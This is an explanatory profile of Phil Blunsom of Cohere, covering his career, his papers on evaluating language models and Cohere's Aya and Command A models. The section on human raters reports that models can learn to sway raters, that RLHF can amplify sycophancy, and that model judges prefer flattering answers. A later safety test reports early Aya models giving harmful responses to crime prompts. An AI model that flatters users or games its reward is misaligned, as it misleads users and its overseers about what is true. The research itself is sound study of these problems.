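# Phil Blunsom at Cohere: research background and views on language model risk

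## Career at Oxford, DeepMind and Cohere

Phil Blunsom is a computer scientist, originally from Australia, who works on natural language processing. Blunsom is chief technology officer of Cohere, a Toronto company that builds large language models for businesses and governments, and is also a professor at the University of Oxford. Before joining Cohere, Blunsom led the language research group at DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory in London, for seven years.

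Cohere sells mainly to organisations for which a wrong answer can be expensive. It has contracts in highly regulated fields, including finance, healthcare, energy and the public sector (Cohere, 2026). In November 2026 the Canadian government announced an equity investment of up to $1.6 billion in the company, according to the University of Toronto's *AI company Cohere, founded by U of T alumni*. Potter (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*, reported an agreement to merge with the German developer Aleph Alpha, subject to regulators' approval. A technical leader at such a firm has a say in how it trains its models, which tests they must pass and what customers hear about their faults. The leader's opinion of the risks is therefore worth knowing, although he or she has a commercial interest in the product.

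A large language model is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. It answers a question by producing a likely continuation. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and after each batch of predictions the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right continuation more probable. A model fresh from pre-training can continue almost any text, but it may well continue a question with more questions. Developers then use post-training to make the model follow instructions and behave as they want, drawing on examples of good answers and people's judgements of which answer is better.

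Language models generate likely text, which may be false. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported by its sources, such as a reference to a court case that never took place. Readers find hallucinations hard to catch because they are worded as confidently as correct answers. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system fetches relevant documents, perhaps from a customer's own files, and the model answers from them, often with citations. This only partly solves the problem, because the search can return the wrong document and the model can still misstate the right one.

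### Melbourne, Edinburgh and Oxford

According to the University of Oxford's *Phil Blunsom* page, Blunsom took a PhD at the University of Melbourne under Timothy Baldwin, Steven Bird and James Curran, then became a research fellow at the University of Edinburgh, where he worked with Miles Osborne on applying machine learning to machine translation. Blunsom moved to Oxford in 2009. According to the research group's Oxford page, *Computational Linguistics*, the move was in October and filled a vacancy left by Stephen Clark, who had gone to Cambridge. Blunsom also became a fellow of St Hugh's College.

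### The translation model of 2013

Most translation systems of the time stored pairs of phrases, estimated from counts how likely one phrase was to translate the other, and assembled translations from these phrases. Kalchbrenner and Blunsom objected in *Recurrent Continuous Translation Models* (2013) that this counting treats every pair as unrelated to the others. Counts for one phrase don't inform the estimates for another with nearly the same meaning, and the estimates for rare or unseen phrases are poor.

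Blunsom and Nal Kalchbrenner, an Oxford doctoral student, dropped the phrase tables, along with the explicit links between source and target words that such systems relied on. Their model computes the probability of a French sentence *f*, given an English sentence *e*, one word at a time:

P(*f* | *e*) = P(*f*₁ | *e*) × P(*f*₂ | *f*₁, *e*) × … × P(*f*ₘ | *f*₁, …, *f*ₘ₋₁, *e*)

Each factor is the probability of the next French word, given the English sentence and all the French words before it.

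The first of the paper's two versions of the model represents each English word as a vector, a list of 256 numbers that start out random and are adjusted during training. A convolutional network then combines adjacent vectors, first in pairs, then in threes, and so on until a single vector represents the sentence. For "the cat sat on the mat", six vectors become five, then three, then one. A recurrent network generates the French translation word by word. At each step, it updates its running state by adding together contributions from the previous state, the latest French word and the English sentence vector. It uses the result to calculate a probability for every word in a French vocabulary of 34,831.

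A weakness of this design, noted in the paper, is that the same sentence vector influences every French word equally, although each French word depends much more on some parts of the English than on others. The second version keeps a separate vector for each run of four English words. It estimates the length of the French sentence from the length of the English one, then converts the four-word vectors into one vector for each French position, so the recurrent network receives a different vector at each step.

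Kalchbrenner and Blunsom trained the models on 144,953 sentence pairs from news commentary, which took about 15 hours on three multicore processors, and ran four tests. The first test measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that would produce the same uncertainty at each step, so lower is better. On news text from 2012, the second version of the model scored 77. The first version scored 142, barely better than the 144 of a strong model built on word alignments.

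For the second test they shuffled the English words in both training and testing, and the second version's perplexity rose from 77 to 178. A French language model with no access to the English scored 181. Nearly everything the second version gained from the English sentence therefore depended on word order.

They then had the second version translate into French, giving it the length of the correct translation. For "the patients are not dead", its most probable sentence was exactly right. For "the patient is sick", the top candidate was *le patient est insuffisante*, "the patient is insufficient", with the wrong gender on the adjective, and the fourth was *le patient est mort*, "the patient is dead". They treat such errors as related words or synonyms, and so as a sign that meaning carries over. That is a fair reading, but "the patient is dead" is also a hallucination, since it is a fluent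 sentence with no support in its source.

The fourth test is the least informative because the models only re-ranked lists of 1,000 candidate translations from cdec, an existing system that Blunsom had helped to build. On the 2012 text, the second version scored 21.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 21.8 for cdec with its twelve engineered features. The paper describes this as matching the state of the art. But cdec's score fell by only 0.2 to 0.5 points when the researchers cut it down to one translation feature and its language model features, so much of the score depended on having a good list of candidates.

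Later researchers kept the general plan but replaced most of the parts. *A Convolutional Encoder Model for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) notes that the second version needs the length of the translation before it can start, and that no earlier convolutional design had matched recurrent networks at reading the source sentence. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) adds that convolutional sentence models of this type lose exact word order, which makes them better suited to judging sentiment than to translating. The shuffling test does not fully answer that criticism, because it shows only that the second version used word order, not that the model kept all of it, and the test did not cover the first version.

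The 2013 paper's claim to priority is still fairly secure. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, by Bahdanau and colleagues, lists it among the first proposals for neural machine translation, in which one large network does the whole job. The textbook chapter *Neural Machine Translation* (2017) also places it among the early steps. Bahdanau and colleagues added the mechanism now known as attention. Before each new word, the network calculates a weight for every position in the source sentence and draws most on the positions with the highest weights. Attention handles the weakness of the first 2013 version more flexibly than a fixed unfolding of four-word runs, because the weights change with each sentence and each word.

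In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network built around attention, and tested it first on translation. One of them was Aidan Gomez, now Cohere's chief executive, according to the speaker biography in Webex's *AI & Enterprise Models*. The transformer became the standard design for large language models. Like the 2013 model, these models calculate the probability of an answer by multiplying next-word probabilities, with the user's prompt in place of the English sentence. They are much larger and learn from general text rather than paired translations.

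### Dark Blue Labs and DeepMind

In 2014 Blunsom co-founded the start-up Dark Blue Labs with the Oxford professor Nando de Freitas and two Oxford computer science graduates, Edward Grefenstette and Karl Moritz Hermann. Google's post *Teaming up with Oxford University on Artificial Intelligence* (2014) names all four as founders. They wanted computers to understand languages such as English, French and Chinese.

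The company was independent only briefly. DeepMind had recruited its four founders by 23 October 2014, when St Hugh's College published *Professor Blunsom part of collaboration with Google DeepMind*. The University of Oxford described the deal as a recruitment and gave no purchase price for the start-up, but it did mention a seven-figure contribution from Google, to be shared by two Oxford departments. Kalchbrenner and two other doctoral students also joined DeepMind.

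Grefenstette and Hermann joined DeepMind full-time, while Blunsom and de Freitas split their time between DeepMind and their research at Oxford. Blunsom remained on leave from the tutor's post at St Hugh's. According to Blunsom's Oxford biography, Blunsom founded DeepMind's natural language research group in London and led it from 2014 to 2021. Salesforce Ventures, an investor in Cohere, also gives the period as seven years from 2014.

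### Chief scientist, then chief technology officer

Cohere, founded in 2019, announced Blunsom's appointment as chief scientist on 11 May 2022 in a post titled "Announcing Cohere London". The directory labindex lists his start date as April 2022, which is plausible given the May announcement, but the directory is weak evidence because it still lists him under his old title.

Gomez wrote the post. According to the summary in Plushcap's *Announcing Cohere London*, Blunsom was to drive research aimed at Cohere's products and continue his academic work at Oxford. The same announcement named Grefenstette, the co-founder from Dark Blue Labs, as head of machine learning. ELLIS Oxford's undated listing, *Phil Blunsom*, gives Blunsom's rank at the university as associate professor.

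On 14 June 2022, about a month after the London announcement, Cohere launched Cohere For AI (2022), a separate non-profit laboratory for open-ended, fundamental machine learning research. Sara Hooker, formerly of Google Brain, headed the laboratory, which was later renamed Cohere Labs. Its papers, including those on language model safety, therefore do not necessarily represent Blunsom's work or views.

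Blunsom moved from chief scientist to chief technology officer in August 2025, when Cohere raised $500 million at a valuation of $6.8 billion. He replaced Saurabh Baji, who had held the job only since March, according to *Cohere secures $500 million USD at $6.8-billion valuation* on BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site. Joelle Pineau, who had run Meta's Fundamental AI Research laboratory, joined in the new post of chief AI officer. Cohere's funding announcement introduced Pineau and a new chief financial officer but did not mention Blunsom's promotion, which the company confirmed to BetaKit.

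Pineau's side of the division is better documented. Hemmadi (2025), in *Cohere lands ex-Meta AI star Joelle Pineau*, described the job as leading research and advising on new products. The TechCrunch report *Cohere hires long-time Meta research head Joelle Pineau* described a broader role, overseeing AI strategy across the research, product and policy teams, and linked the hiring to a judgement that Cohere's models had fallen behind the best. BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs* reported that Pineau also took over responsibility for Cohere Labs after Hooker announced plans to leave, and that Fadaee would succeed Hooker.

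It is less clear which responsibilities Blunsom gave up and which Blunsom kept. Blunsom's old title, chief scientist, had been tied to research, which Pineau now oversaw. If TechCrunch described Pineau's remit correctly, Pineau also oversaw strategy for the policy team. Blunsom's evidence to the House of Lords in September 2023, given as chief scientist two years before the change, may therefore not represent the company's present position.

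Blunsom was still chief technology officer on 15 June 2026, when Cohere announced a larger London office and said that he and Gomez both work from the United Kingdom. Cohere's company history page has an undated list of executives, with Blunsom in the same post and Pineau as chief AI officer.

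## Research on testing language models

Between 2015 and 2023 Blunsom co-wrote four papers on how researchers test language models, the first three at DeepMind and the last at Cohere. Each is about a way a good score can mislead. The papers deal with accuracy and fair comparison, and none measures catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of a thousand deaths or billions of pounds of damage. The models he and his co-authors tested are long obsolete, so the scores below don't show how current models perform.

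### Questions made from news articles

A neural network needs many examples to learn to answer questions about documents, but the collections available in 2015 held only hundreds. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) found an easy way to make about a million. Blunsom is the last of the seven authors. The others are Karl Moritz Hermann and Edward Grefenstette, who had founded Dark Blue Labs with Blunsom, and Tomáš Kočiský, Lasse Espeholt, Will Kay and Mustafa Suleyman.

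The websites of CNN and the *Daily Mail* summarised their articles in a few bullet points. To make a question, the researchers removed one name from a bullet point, and the model had to find it in the article. One question read "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says". The answer was Oisin Tymon, the BBC producer whom Clarkson had allegedly struck.

Some questions of this kind can be answered without reading the article. In a headline about a bra that helps you beat breast X, a program that has only counted which words tend to occur together in the *Daily Mail* can predict that X is "cancer". To prevent this, the researchers used software to find the words in each article that referred to the same person or thing and replace them with a code, so that Tymon became "ent193". The codes changed at random each time the model was given the article, so it could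 not use anything it had learned about Clarkson elsewhere. With this safeguard, Hermann and colleagues wrote, "performance on our two corpora truly measures reading comprehension capability".

On the CNN questions, always choosing the most frequent name gave 33.2% accuracy. A simple rule that compared the question's words with the words around each name reached 50.9%, and the best neural network reached 63.8%. The best networks used attention, and making all the attention weights equal reduced accuracy to 39.4%. This is good evidence that attention helped, but it doesn't show how much comprehension the questions required.

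In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (2016), Chen, Bolton and Manning suspected that the 2015 paper had compared its networks with weak baselines. They built a conventional classifier from simple clues, such as how often a name occurred and whether the words beside it matched those in the question. It scored 67.9% on CNN, higher than every network in the 2015 paper. Their simplified attention network scored 73.6% on CNN and 76.6% on the *Daily Mail*.

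They also read 100 of the CNN questions by hand. In 54 of them, a sentence in the article repeated or paraphrased the question, and in another 19 a partial match was enough to identify the answer. Only two required the reader to combine several sentences, although Hermann and colleagues had said that most questions did. The sample is small, but two in 100 is hard to reconcile with that claim.

Of the remaining 25 questions, eight were faulty because the software had mixed up who was who, and 17 were too ambiguous or difficult for a person to answer with confidence. Hermann and colleagues had noticed both problems but had not counted how often they occurred. Their appendix includes an article in which "Kate Middleton" and "The Duchess of Cambridge" received different codes, so a model could name the right woman and still be marked wrong. If a quarter of the questions are bad, a score in the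 mid-seventies is near the ceiling, and the test can barely distinguish between good systems.

Chen and colleagues accepted the argument for the codes and still thought the data valuable for training. But they argued that the score mostly measured skill at finding one relevant sentence and recognising a paraphrase. That skill is useful, though it is much less than understanding a document.

### Tuning old models as carefully as new ones

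Researchers who propose a new design spend weeks adjusting its settings, then compare it with published scores for older designs that may have had less attention. This can make the comparison unfair even if the test is sound. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) examined how many claimed advances would still be improvements if every design received equal care. Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Blunsom were all at DeepMind, and Blunsom also gave an Oxford affiliation.

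Their main measure was perplexity, which Kalchbrenner and Blunsom had used for translation in 2013. For a text of *N* words, the definition is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(word | earlier words))

If a model gives the three words in "the cat slept" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the natural logarithms are −0.693, −1.386 and −2.079, which average −1.386. Reversing the sign and taking the exponential gives a perplexity of 4, meaning the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. If it had given "slept" a probability of only 1/1,000, the perplexity would have been 20, so a single poorly predicted word can raise perplexity sharply. Perplexity doesn't measure whether a text is true, so a model that expects a common falsehood scores well on a text that repeats it.

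Melis and colleagues compared three designs. The oldest was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997 with gates that control what it keeps in its running state. The others, both from 2016, were the recurrent highway network and a design that a computer search had picked from thousands of candidates. They compared the designs at equal sizes, with either 10 million or 24 million adjustable numbers. An automatic tuner searched for each design's best settings, such as the learning rate and how much of the network to switch off at random during training.

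The table gives perplexities for models with roughly 24 to 28 million parameters on two standard text datasets, Penn Treebank and Wikitext-2. Lower perplexity is better.

| Design | Penn Treebank, earlier published score | Penn Treebank, equal tuning | Wikitext-2, equal tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| Computer-designed network | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

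All three designs improved on Penn Treebank, but the LSTM improved most and went from last place to first. Even an LSTM with only 10 million parameters scored 59.6, better than the published scores of both newer designs. Settings mattered just as much on Wikitext-2, where earlier researchers had reused settings chosen for Penn Treebank. A one-layer LSTM improved from 76.3 with those settings to 65.9 with settings chosen for Wikitext-2, a larger gap than the one between the LSTM and the computer-designed network.

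To find out how much the scores depended on luck, the researchers retrained their best models from different random starting points. Scores varied by about 0.4 or 0.5. Allowing for other noise, the researchers treated a difference of 1.0 as reliable. By that standard, the LSTM's lead of 1.4 on Penn Treebank is real but small.

The result was less clear on a third collection, Enwik8, where models predict text one character at a time. The designs scored nearly the same as each other and slightly worse than the best published result, probably because the researchers trained them for only about a tenth as long as their competitors did. The researchers could not rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs. However, Stephen Merity and colleagues, working in parallel, got LSTM scores of 57.3 and 65.8 on the two word collections, so the finding did not depend on DeepMind's set-up alone.

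The larger difficulty is that tuning a single model took about 1,500 trials, and Melis and colleagues admitted they had no practical solution for researchers without that much computing power. Transformers soon replaced all three designs, so their ranking no longer matters.

### Text from after the training data

Researchers commonly shuffled their text before dividing it into training and test sets, so a model might be tested on news from a month that its training data also covered. Customers, however, use models on text written after training. *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) measured the difference in performance between these two cases. The paper has fourteen authors, all at DeepMind, with Angeliki Lazaridou first and Blunsom last.

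Blunsom and his co-authors trained two copies of a 287-million-parameter transformer on equal amounts of text. One copy saw nothing published after September 2017, while the other's training text included articles from 2018 and 2019. They tested both on the same 24,000 unseen documents from those two years. The outdated copy's perplexity was 6% higher on one news collection, 8% higher on scientific abstracts and 16% higher on a larger news collection. For the larger news collection, over a third of the up-to-date copy's training text came from the test period, which helps to explain the large gap. On all three collections, the gap widened as the test documents got further from 2017.

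Predictions of names and numbers worsened most. For 287 words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok", the outdated model's perplexity was 110, compared with 22 for all words. It was 695 the first time such a word appeared in a document but only 76 the second time if the first was still in the model's context window, because the model could then copy the word.

Increasing the model's size did not slow its decline on newer text. The researchers trained a model with 448 million parameters, about 60% more than the original, and its perplexity was 5.5% lower overall but rose at much the same rate. By the end of 2019, the smaller model trained on more recent data outperformed it. The researchers compared only two sizes, both tiny by present standards, so the result is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

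Lazaridou and colleagues also tested models on two kinds of question. The first kind asked who held particular government posts in 2019, and accuracy dropped substantially as the training cutoff moved back towards 2012. Even the answers from the model trained on 2019 news mixed up the American and Russian presidents. The second kind came with a news article containing the answer. On such questions about 2009, a model trained on text up to the end of 2008 did exactly as well as one trained on text up to a year later, which supports retrieval as a remedy for outdated knowledge. Another remedy, continuing to train the model on each new document, cut perplexity on the new words from 110 to 66 but made the model worse at predicting older text.

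Research from 2025 and 2026 supports the main finding with some qualifications. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained small models, each on web text from a single year. The models' predictions got worse as the gap between the training year and the test year grew, and more so when the test year came later. Current large models are less consistent. On newer material, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models did worse at predicting scientific citations but better at answering questions about the news. In both cases, old scores were a poor guide to performance on newer material. Across 19 open models and 12 sets of tasks, predicting the next year's score from the latest year's alone gave about a third less error than averaging the scores from all earlier years.

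The size of the drop also depends on how researchers write the questions. In one experiment in *Test of Time* (2025), GPT-4 did 1.0 percentage point worse on events after its training data ended, but 2.8 points better once another model had reworded the same questions. It is also hard to establish when a model's training data ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that a single model can have several partial cutoffs, and that the date its developer gives can be wrong by months or years.

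More capable models still have this problem. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of legal questions, reviews earlier experiments in which newer models were more capable but often declined faster on questions about the future. It also describes tests in which eight leading models gave outdated medical answers, often because older literature dominated their training text. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), further training on recent text modestly improved five of six models on questions about later events.

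Search helps more, but it introduces a fault that the 2021 experiment could not show because it supplied only one article with each question. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested models on facts that change quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% of the questions correctly without web search and 70.1% with it. When the two best systems failed, it was most often because they found the right page but relied on a conflicting one. Experts had refined some of the questions until leading models failed, so ordinary users should see fewer errors.

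### What human raters miss

Developers use people's judgements of answers, known as human preference feedback, to rank and train language models. In the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model can therefore learn to produce whatever sways the raters.

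Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked what a single preference score leaves out. Tom Hosking was at the University of Edinburgh, and Max Bartolo, like Blunsom, was at Cohere. The three collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them from four language models, including two of Cohere's. One group of paid crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 by their own standards. Another group checked each text for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, misrepresenting the request, refusing a reasonable request, and acting as if the chatbot were a person. The last of these is close to Blunsom's warning to the House of Lords that month about treating models as human.

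The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusals lowered it most. Factual mistakes and misrepresentations lowered it much less, so a model could please its raters by answering every question, even if it got some wrong. Four kinds of error, including harmful content, had no measurable effect, but each appeared in under 1% of the answers. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about how people rate dangerous answers.

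In a second experiment, hidden instructions changed the models' tone. Because this might also change the number of real mistakes, the three authors checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers that each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | The authors |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
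| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authors found the most mistakes in the assertive answers, but crowdworkers reported the fewest there. The cautious answers contained fewer mistakes, perhaps because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but crowdworkers trusted them least. The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and earned 60 pence for each pair of answers they checked.

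The figures are rough because 300 answers across five styles of instruction come to only about 60 per style. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance. The authors also knew what they were looking for, and they concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. Still, neither problem seems large enough to explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

The paper's evidence on training is weaker. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, which does not show which causes which. Meta's Llama 2, trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary because the two models differed in other ways. Cohere researchers made the comparison, and they found their own company's model to be the most "humble". They suggested using trained annotators,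 or several per answer, to reduce bias in the ratings.

Much of the later research concerns sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user whether or not the user is right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out the mechanism mathematically. On questions where the user states something false, if agreeing earns a higher average reward than correcting the mistake, even mild training on that reward makes the model agree more often. Training thus amplifies a bias that comes from the raters.

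It is less certain how biased the raters are. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three large collections of human preferences and finds that the preferred answers were only slightly more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. This counts against the simple claim that human feedback teaches flattery, though the effect could still be stronger on particular subjects.

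*compar:IA* (2026) describes a public French government site where people compare two models' answers and vote. The site's developers warn that longer and more confident answers may win without being better informed. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), when developers stop a reward model from favouring long answers, the optimisation pressure is most likely to shift to sycophancy and expressed confidence.

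Replacing the human raters with models is not safe either. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), language models acting as judges preferred the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

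## Cohere's retrieval, multilingual and enterprise models

Blunsom co-wrote the papers that introduced several of Cohere's models, but it is hard to tell from the author lists who did what. *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) presented a model that follows instructions in 101 languages. Blunsom is twelfth of its 17 authors. The corresponding authors are Ahmet Üstün and Sara Hooker of Cohere For AI, and Aya was that laboratory's project. Three months later, *Aya 23* (Aryabumi, Dang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the model's successor. Hooker and Üstün are again the corresponding authors, and Blunsom is in the middle of the list. A revised version posted eight days after the first lists five more authors, including Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez.

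Cohere's *Command A* (2025), which describes the company's main model for businesses, lists more than 200 authors alphabetically. Blunsom's work can be traced more specifically in the model's attention layers, for which Cohere refers readers to *Rope to Nope and Back Again* (2025), a paper he wrote with Bowen Yang and five others. Ordinary attention compares each new word with everything before it, which takes a lot of memory on long documents. In Command A, three of every four attention layers use only nearby text, and the fourth uses all of it. On a text of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the model stores about a third as much attention data as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

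Blunsom was chief scientist when all three papers appeared, and so reasonably deserves some credit for the general direction of the Command models and some responsibility for their faults. Blunsom's link to Aya is weaker and consists mainly of the Cohere models and data that Hooker's laboratory used.

### Aya and the shortage of data

English was the main language in 73% of the popular collections of instructions and answers for post-training. Üstün and colleagues gathered 203 million examples by other means, mostly by using templates to turn existing datasets into instructions. A template can turn a collection of news summaries, for example, into requests to summarise an article. At least two people checked every template in the largest collection. They threw out half of the English templates and over a third of the others for faults such as very short answers and near-duplicate wording.

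In a parallel project lasting a year, 2,997 people from 110 countries wrote or corrected 204,000 examples in 65 languages. The researchers used software to translate English datasets into 93 languages. They also had Cohere's Command model answer about 62,000 English prompts and translated the results. Cohere's terms of use forbid training other models on Command's answers, so the company made an exception.

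The training run was limited to 25 million examples, 70% of which were machine translations. Examples from native speakers made up 10%, so each appeared about 12 times. The base model was mT5, a 13-billion-parameter model from 2019. It was old and fairly weak, but no other open model had been pre-trained on so many languages.

Aya did better than mT0, an earlier model that was built on the same base and covered 46 languages. On translated four-option exam questions, Aya scored 37.3% and mT0 scored 31.5%. Both scores are low, since guessing would give 25%. Professional annotators in seven languages preferred Aya's answers to those of mT0 and an extended version of mT0 about 77% of the time. But they also reported repetition, factual errors and bad grammar, especially in Russian and Serbian. The researchers suspected that mistranslated training data was a large part of the cause.

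As a judge, GPT-4 favoured Aya even more than people did, including in some cases where Aya's answer contained hallucinations. Aya's answers averaged 310 characters and mT0's only 49, so Üstün and colleagues assumed that length had influenced GPT-4's ratings to some extent.

Aya 23 covers 23 languages. The more languages share a model's limited parameters, the worse it tends to do in each, an effect known as the curse of multilinguality. Aryabumi and colleagues therefore gave more capacity to fewer languages. They chose the 23 that Cohere had used in pre-training its Command models, because it is difficult to add a language afterwards. The larger version, with 35 billion parameters, is Command R with further training. Command R+ wrote the answers in the synthetic data directly in all 23 languages, so this part of the training no longer relied on translated answers.

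The 35-billion-parameter version of Aya 23 scored 58.2% on the exam questions, compared with 41.1% for the first Aya. On school mathematics problems in seven languages, it scored 53.7%, compared with 8.1%. Even the smaller version of Aya 23, which has 8 billion parameters to the first Aya's 13 billion, reached 36.6% in mathematics, so size does not explain the improvement. But the researchers changed both the base model and the number of languages, and a modern base could account for much of the gain, so the comparison is weak evidence about breadth versus depth. Mixtral, a French company's model that officially supported only five languages, beat Aya 23 on the exam questions in German, French and Spanish, but scored clearly lower in Arabic, Hindi and Vietnamese.

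The paper includes a safety test in six languages, with 120 prompts that ask for help with crime, physical harm or misinformation. GPT-4 judged that the first Aya gave a harmful response to 84.0% of them, the small Aya 23 to 51.9% and the large one to 26.2%. None of the three had received safety training aimed at such prompts. Üstün and colleagues had also made a safer version of the first Aya, which human experts judged to give 78% to 89% fewer harmful responses.

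*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), an outside audit of 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026, treats Cohere's Aya family as the best example of transparent reporting. Only four releases came with results from multilingual safety tests, two from Cohere (Tiny Aya and Command A) and two from Anthropic. The audit also puts Command R+ among the models with sparse multilingual evidence, and finds that even the most open developers rarely check whether test questions had leaked into the training data.

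In April 2026 Cohere removed two later Aya models from its paid service and recommended Command models for chat instead, according to its *Retirement of Embed v2.0 and Aya Expanse / Vision 8B* (2026).

### How Cohere trained Command A

Command A has 111 billion parameters and supports the same 23 languages as Aya 23. It runs on two A100 or H100 chips, few enough that a bank or ministry can run the model on its own premises. Cohere also released the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, for non-commercial use.

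Cohere pre-trained the model on web text, code, purchased data and text generated by other models. For the last 50,000 steps, it switched to selected high-quality data and gradually lengthened the passages from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens so the model could handle long documents.

In post-training, Cohere first trained a single model to follow instructions, then trained six copies of it as experts in code, safety, retrieval, mathematics, multilingual work and general long-document tasks. It merged these into one model, trained six new experts from that model by reinforcement learning, and merged those too. The reward in reinforcement learning varied with the subject. For example, the code expert's reward rose as its code passed more software tests, while the safety expert was trained on pairs of better and worse answers.

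Merging means averaging the experts' parameters:

θ = Σ *w*ᵢθᵢ, where Σ *w*ᵢ = 1

Here θᵢ is the full list of numbers in expert *i*, and *w*ᵢ is that expert's share of the average. Suppose there are only three experts, and that one particular number is 0.8 in the code expert, 0.2 in the safety expert and 0.5 in the retrieval expert. With shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the merged number is:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.56

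If the developers raise the safety expert's share to 0.5 and cut the code expert's to 0.3, the result is 0.44, which is closer to the safety expert's value. They repeat this calculation for every number in the model. Since the shares add up to 1, raising one expert's share always lowers another's.

The expert networks could be averaged because they started from the same model and each also trained on a little data from the other fields, which kept them compatible. Cohere's teams chose each expert's share of the average by trial and error, raising it when the merged model did badly in that expert's field. Averaging is quick, but the teams tracked about 500 measures, so testing each merged model took far longer than making it.

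Cohere reports that merging lowered scores by 1.8% on average, with the largest losses in code. For example, the code expert scored 64.6% at translating programs into Python from COBOL, an old language still common in banking, while the finished Command A scored 55.7%.

In the last stage, which it calls polishing, Cohere trained the merged model on answers that a reward model scored highly, then alternated between two kinds of preference training until human ratings stopped improving. In human annotators' ratings, the model's win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 43.2% before polishing to 50.4% afterwards on general tasks, and from 30.0% to 46.8% on code. Ties counted as half a win.

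Blunsom, Hosking and Bartolo had criticised this kind of rating, and Cohere cites their study as a warning about human assessment. Cohere used specially trained annotators, one of the remedies the three researchers had suggested. But the annotators particularly liked Command A's handling of format and style, so the win rates don't show how much polishing improved the accuracy of the answers.

The table compares Command A with two other open models of the time, using Cohere's figures. All the scores are percentages.

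| Test | Command A | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 80.0 | 70.2 | 77.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 50.8 | 59.1 | 50.5 |
| Simulated customer service (Taubench) | 51.7 | 39.1 | 21.0 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 26.8 | 45.8 | 29.4 |

Command A was strong for its size at customer service and weak at repairing software, which Cohere had not trained it to do. Its customer service was also inconsistent. In the simulated shop, it completed a task 60.0% of the time on a single attempt, but succeeded on all four attempts only 40.4% of the time. The paper's comparisons may not be fully reliable, because it gives GPT-4o a score of 53.6% on the science test in one place and 46.0% in another. Later models have beaten all of these scores.

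### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant, "How many days of unused leave can I carry into next year?" The answer is in the staff handbook, which allows up to five days with a manager's approval.

The company has already run its documents through an embedding model, which converts each passage into a vector so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. The system converts the question in the same way and fetches the passages with the closest vectors, perhaps fifty. This search is fast but imprecise, so a second model, the reranker, then compares the question with each passage and puts the most relevant first. Cohere's documentation for its Rerank 4.0 model gives the example of the question "What is the capital of the United States?" and a passage about Carson City, the capital of Nevada. The passage matches words in the question but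 is about the wrong city, so a good reranker should move it down the list.

Command A receives the question with the best few passages and answers, "Five days, if your manager approves," citing the paragraph in the handbook. Cohere trained it to do this on examples that ended in cited answers.

Each step can go wrong. The search may return last year's handbook, and an accurate summary of it could still mislead the employee. If the search misses the right passage, the reranker cannot recover it. Even with the right passage, the model may leave out the manager's approval, or add that the company pays for any remaining days and cite the same paragraph, which doesn't mention payment. The false citation is perhaps the most dangerous mistake, because people are less likely to check a claim that has a citation.

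Cohere tested Command A on questions about workplace policies and technical manuals, with reference answers written by people. The source passages sometimes exceeded 10,000 tokens, and some questions could not be answered from them. On a correctness scale from 1 to 5, Command A averaged 4.73, practically the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 4.72 and well above Cohere's previous model, Command R+, at 4.25.

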